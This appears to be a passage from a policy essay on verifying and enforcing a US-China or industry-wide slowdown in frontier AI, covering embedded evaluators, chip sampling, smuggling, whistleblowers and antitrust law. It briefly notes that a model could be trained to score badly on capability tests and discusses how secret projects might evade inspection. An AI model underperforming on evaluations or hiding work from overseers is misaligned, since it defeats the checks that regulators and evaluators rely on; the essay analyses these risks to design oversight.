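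The American position had barely changed by November 19, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

That month, Amodei set out five principles for an American law. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with almost no human involvement, and pace the development of the most advanced AI more generally. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Congress hasn't passed such a law, so the principles remain suggestions for other companies.

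### What would make an agreement hold

An agreement needs to clearly define what it limits so that everyone can recognise a violation. Rivals also have to discover a violation before the violator benefits from it, and respond in a way that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied.

Defining a slowdown is hard. Governments could limit the release of new models, but companies would still be free to use their best models privately to build better ones. They could limit scores on capability tests, but a company could train its model to do badly on them. The amount of computing used in a training run is easier to measure, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. A limit on how much AI research AI may do would address Amodei's main worry most directly. However, engineers already use AI for much of their work, and there is no agreed way to measure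 how much of the progress is due to people.

A rule requiring a minimum wait, say 90 days, between training a model and using it for research is easier to check, as is a ban on using it until named evaluators have reported. A company could still argue about what counts as a new model, but outsiders could at least compare dates.

The faster a cheater can advance, the sooner its rivals need to discover the cheating. Suppose everyone agrees to advance at half the usual speed, and one company secretly breaks the agreement. The table shows the lead it would gain before its rivals found out, in months of progress at the usual speed.

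| Speed of the secret project | Found after 1 month | Found after 4 months | Found after 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual speed | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Twice the usual speed | 1.5 | 6 | 18 |
| Five times the usual speed | 4.5 | 18 | 54 |

At the usual speed of AI research, an inspection every four months would probably be enough, since the two-month lead a cheat might gain is no bigger than the leads companies already gain and lose. If AI made research five times faster, the same inspections could let a cheat get a year and a half ahead. An agreement that started before AI research sped up could therefore work with much slower and less intrusive checks.

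The response to cheating matters as much as detecting it. Suppose cheating would earn a company $20 billion, and a regulator that caught it would take away the $20 billion and add a fine. A fine above $5 billion is enough to deter the company if the regulator catches 80% of cheats, but the fine has to be above $80 billion if it catches only 20%.

No court can fine China or the United States like this. If one of them cheated, the other would probably start racing again. The threat of a renewed race would deter a country that preferred the slowdown, as in a trust dilemma, but it would do little to deter one that wanted to win, because that country would keep the lead it gained by cheating. Deterring such a country requires a response that removes the lead, such as cutting off the country's supply of chips until the others have caught up.

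### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies now have outside evaluators who could notice a broken promise. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like its employees'. According to *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements OpenAI announced in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

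This improves on the six days that outside investigators had at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. People who stay for months can learn what normal work looks like, so they are more likely to notice when something changes. It also helps that METR is in both companies, because each company has more reason to keep a promise if the same people can see whether its rival is keeping it.

But the evaluators can only observe and publish. They can't stop a training run, and delaying a report on request could use up the few months in which a warning would still help.

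Karpf doubts that the evaluators will be independent at all. Amodei compares them to the examiners who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit examiners because the law requires it. He also thinks that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff beside them will end up applying for jobs at the company. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed, and quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

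These are good objections to a permanent voluntary system. Amodei partly accepts them, since he wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every leading company. But a legal requirement wouldn't be enough if each company could still choose and pay its own evaluators.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests a remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared the usual system with one in which auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and had their work spot-checked. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because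 measuring pollution is much easier than judging whether an AI system is safe. Still, AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors.

### Chips and secret projects

An evaluator at Anthropic can't see what a company in another country is doing. Most proposals for checking on foreign companies rely on tracking computing power, because training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make those chips, and the data centres that hold them use enough electricity to be hard to hide.

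In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues assume that states will use all their resources to cheat, including spies and hackers. They still conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, although the more ambitious agreements would need a lot of preparation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe several largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A state might get past one method but would struggle to get past them all. However, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this equipment.

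Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which inspectors would compare with the owner's records. If a forbidden project used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the project's chips. If the project used only 0.1%, the chance would fall to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95%.

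Unregistered chips are the harder problem. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be far lower or higher. If the United States can't track chips it has banned from export, it would struggle to assure China, or itself, that no large secret collection exists. Registering chips at the factory would help with new ones but not with those already sold.

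Counting chips also becomes less useful over time. Researchers at Epoch AI found that between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. AI that improves AI could speed this up. So chip monitoring can probably support an agreement for a few years, but it can't support a permanent one unless governments keep lowering the limit or find a way to slow the research.

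Past arms treaties give reasons for both hope and worry about secret AI projects. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, for 13 years. Few people would have expected either government to accept that ten years earlier. An advanced AI project is bigger and easier to see than a biological weapons laboratory, but harder to identify than a missile, because the same data centre can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers.

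Employees may be the best protection against secrecy. If 500 people worked on a secret project and each had a 1% chance per year of telling someone outside, the project would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for a year. Researchers spoke publicly after Jacob Coxon resigned, which suggests that American companies would struggle to keep such a project quiet. People would be much less likely to talk in a military laboratory, or in a country that imprisons leakers, so this protection is weakest against the projects that Americans worry about most.

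### Competition law

American companies also face a legal obstacle to slowing down together. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like that. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to make such agreements. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust.

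AI companies could reply that they were limiting danger, whereas the carmakers were limiting a safety improvement. American courts might not accept this. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies can't excuse an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

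Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. 凤凰网 says he wants legal backing so that companies can coordinate on safety without provoking antitrust action. The regular meetings on safety standards under the White House accord are probably easier to defend than an agreement to limit the pace of development. But the president's signature on the accord doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that defended their price-fixing by pointing to the apparent approval of federal officials.

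Antitrust law exists for good reasons, and they apply to an agreement between AI companies to slow down. A slowdown could be very profitable for the leading companies, because they could spend less on training while still charging for the models they already have. If nobody else checked their agreement, it might protect their profits more than the public.

Each company could avoid the antitrust problem by slowing down independently, but then the companies would have made no promises to each other. The government could also sponsor an agreement. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement the government has approved, and officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The simplest solution would be for Congress to set the limits itself, because companies then wouldn't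 need an agreement. That would also answer the objection that every promise so far is voluntary.

Until then, the voluntary promises may have slightly more force than critics suggest. A company that falsely tells customers or shareholders it has independent audits risks a case for deception or securities fraud. Most of the accord's signatories are publicly traded, and Anthropic has been since November. But the threat of such a case can only make companies tell the truth about their controls, not slow down.

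### Who gains from a slower pace

Karpf thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he wrote that pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on how governments design it. Suppose the leader has a score of 174 on Epoch AI's index, a rival has 166, and both gain two points a month, so the rival is four months behind. Limiting both to one point a month would keep the gap at eight points but put the rival eight months behind. If instead nobody could go above 180 until evaluators were satisfied, the leader would reach that cap in three months and have to wait, and the rival would catch up after seven months.

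A speed limit would therefore protect Anthropic's lead, while a ceiling would remove most of it. We can infer little about Anthropic's motives from its support for a speed limit, but support for a ceiling while it was ahead would be strong evidence against Karpf's view. Amodei has since taken some positions that could cost his company money. In November, he opposed letting a federal law override most state laws on AI safety, and said that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. In any case, a proposal that benefits its author can still be right, so Karpf's objection is a better reason to have someone else write the rules than to have no rules.

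Trump objects that people who want to slow down are trying to stop American progress while the country is "leading China by a lot". But a larger lead would let American companies slow down for longer before China caught up. If they halved their speed and Chinese companies kept going at theirs, an eight-month lead, CAISI's April estimate, would last 16 months and delay dangerous systems by eight. A three-month lead would last six months and delay them by three.

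So the United States could slow down for a while without falling behind. But it could not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for unless China also slowed down, either by agreement or because it lacked American work to copy. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips. In an earlier essay, he argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies slowed down, and that nobody had a good way to stop them. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei now supports three bills meant to restrain China.

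Export controls could make an agreement harder to reach, because China has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place with fewer chips. They could also give the United States something to offer, such as letting China buy more chips for ordinary uses if inspectors could check what the chips were running. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting much smaller, for example by exchanging technical information that isn't sensitive.

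Xi's calls for coordination are weak evidence that China would accept inspections. A country that is behind gains from any slowdown by the leading country, so it can ask for one whether or not it intends to slow down itself. Trump's refusals don't show that China would cheat, either. The United States hasn't made an offer that would test China's intentions, and it could discuss one without conceding anything, because an offer can depend on China accepting the same limits and checks.

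### Signs that restraint is holding

The pace has not visibly slowed so far. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by five points between October and early November, more than twice the usual monthly gain. A single jump is weak evidence, and the companies probably began training the models behind it before September. If they are deliberately slowing down, the top score should rise more slowly over the next six months, and developers should test each new model for longer before using it for research.

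The best evidence of restraint would be a company doing something it would rather not do. If Anthropic held back a finished model for three months because METR said it wasn't safe enough, and OpenAI didn't use those months to overtake it, that would show much more restraint than another joint statement. The evaluators' independence will also be tested when they publish something that badly embarrasses their host. If they keep their desks and access afterward, Karpf's comparison with Enron will look less apt.

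A good early sign would be one government using the new channel to tell the other about a real incident before the other had discovered it. An agreed list of reportable incidents would make that more likely. A joint trial at one data centre in each country would be better still. The owners would try to hide a forbidden training run, and the other country's inspectors would try to find it. Neither country would have to slow down to take part, and both would learn whether they could trust an agreement before relying on one.
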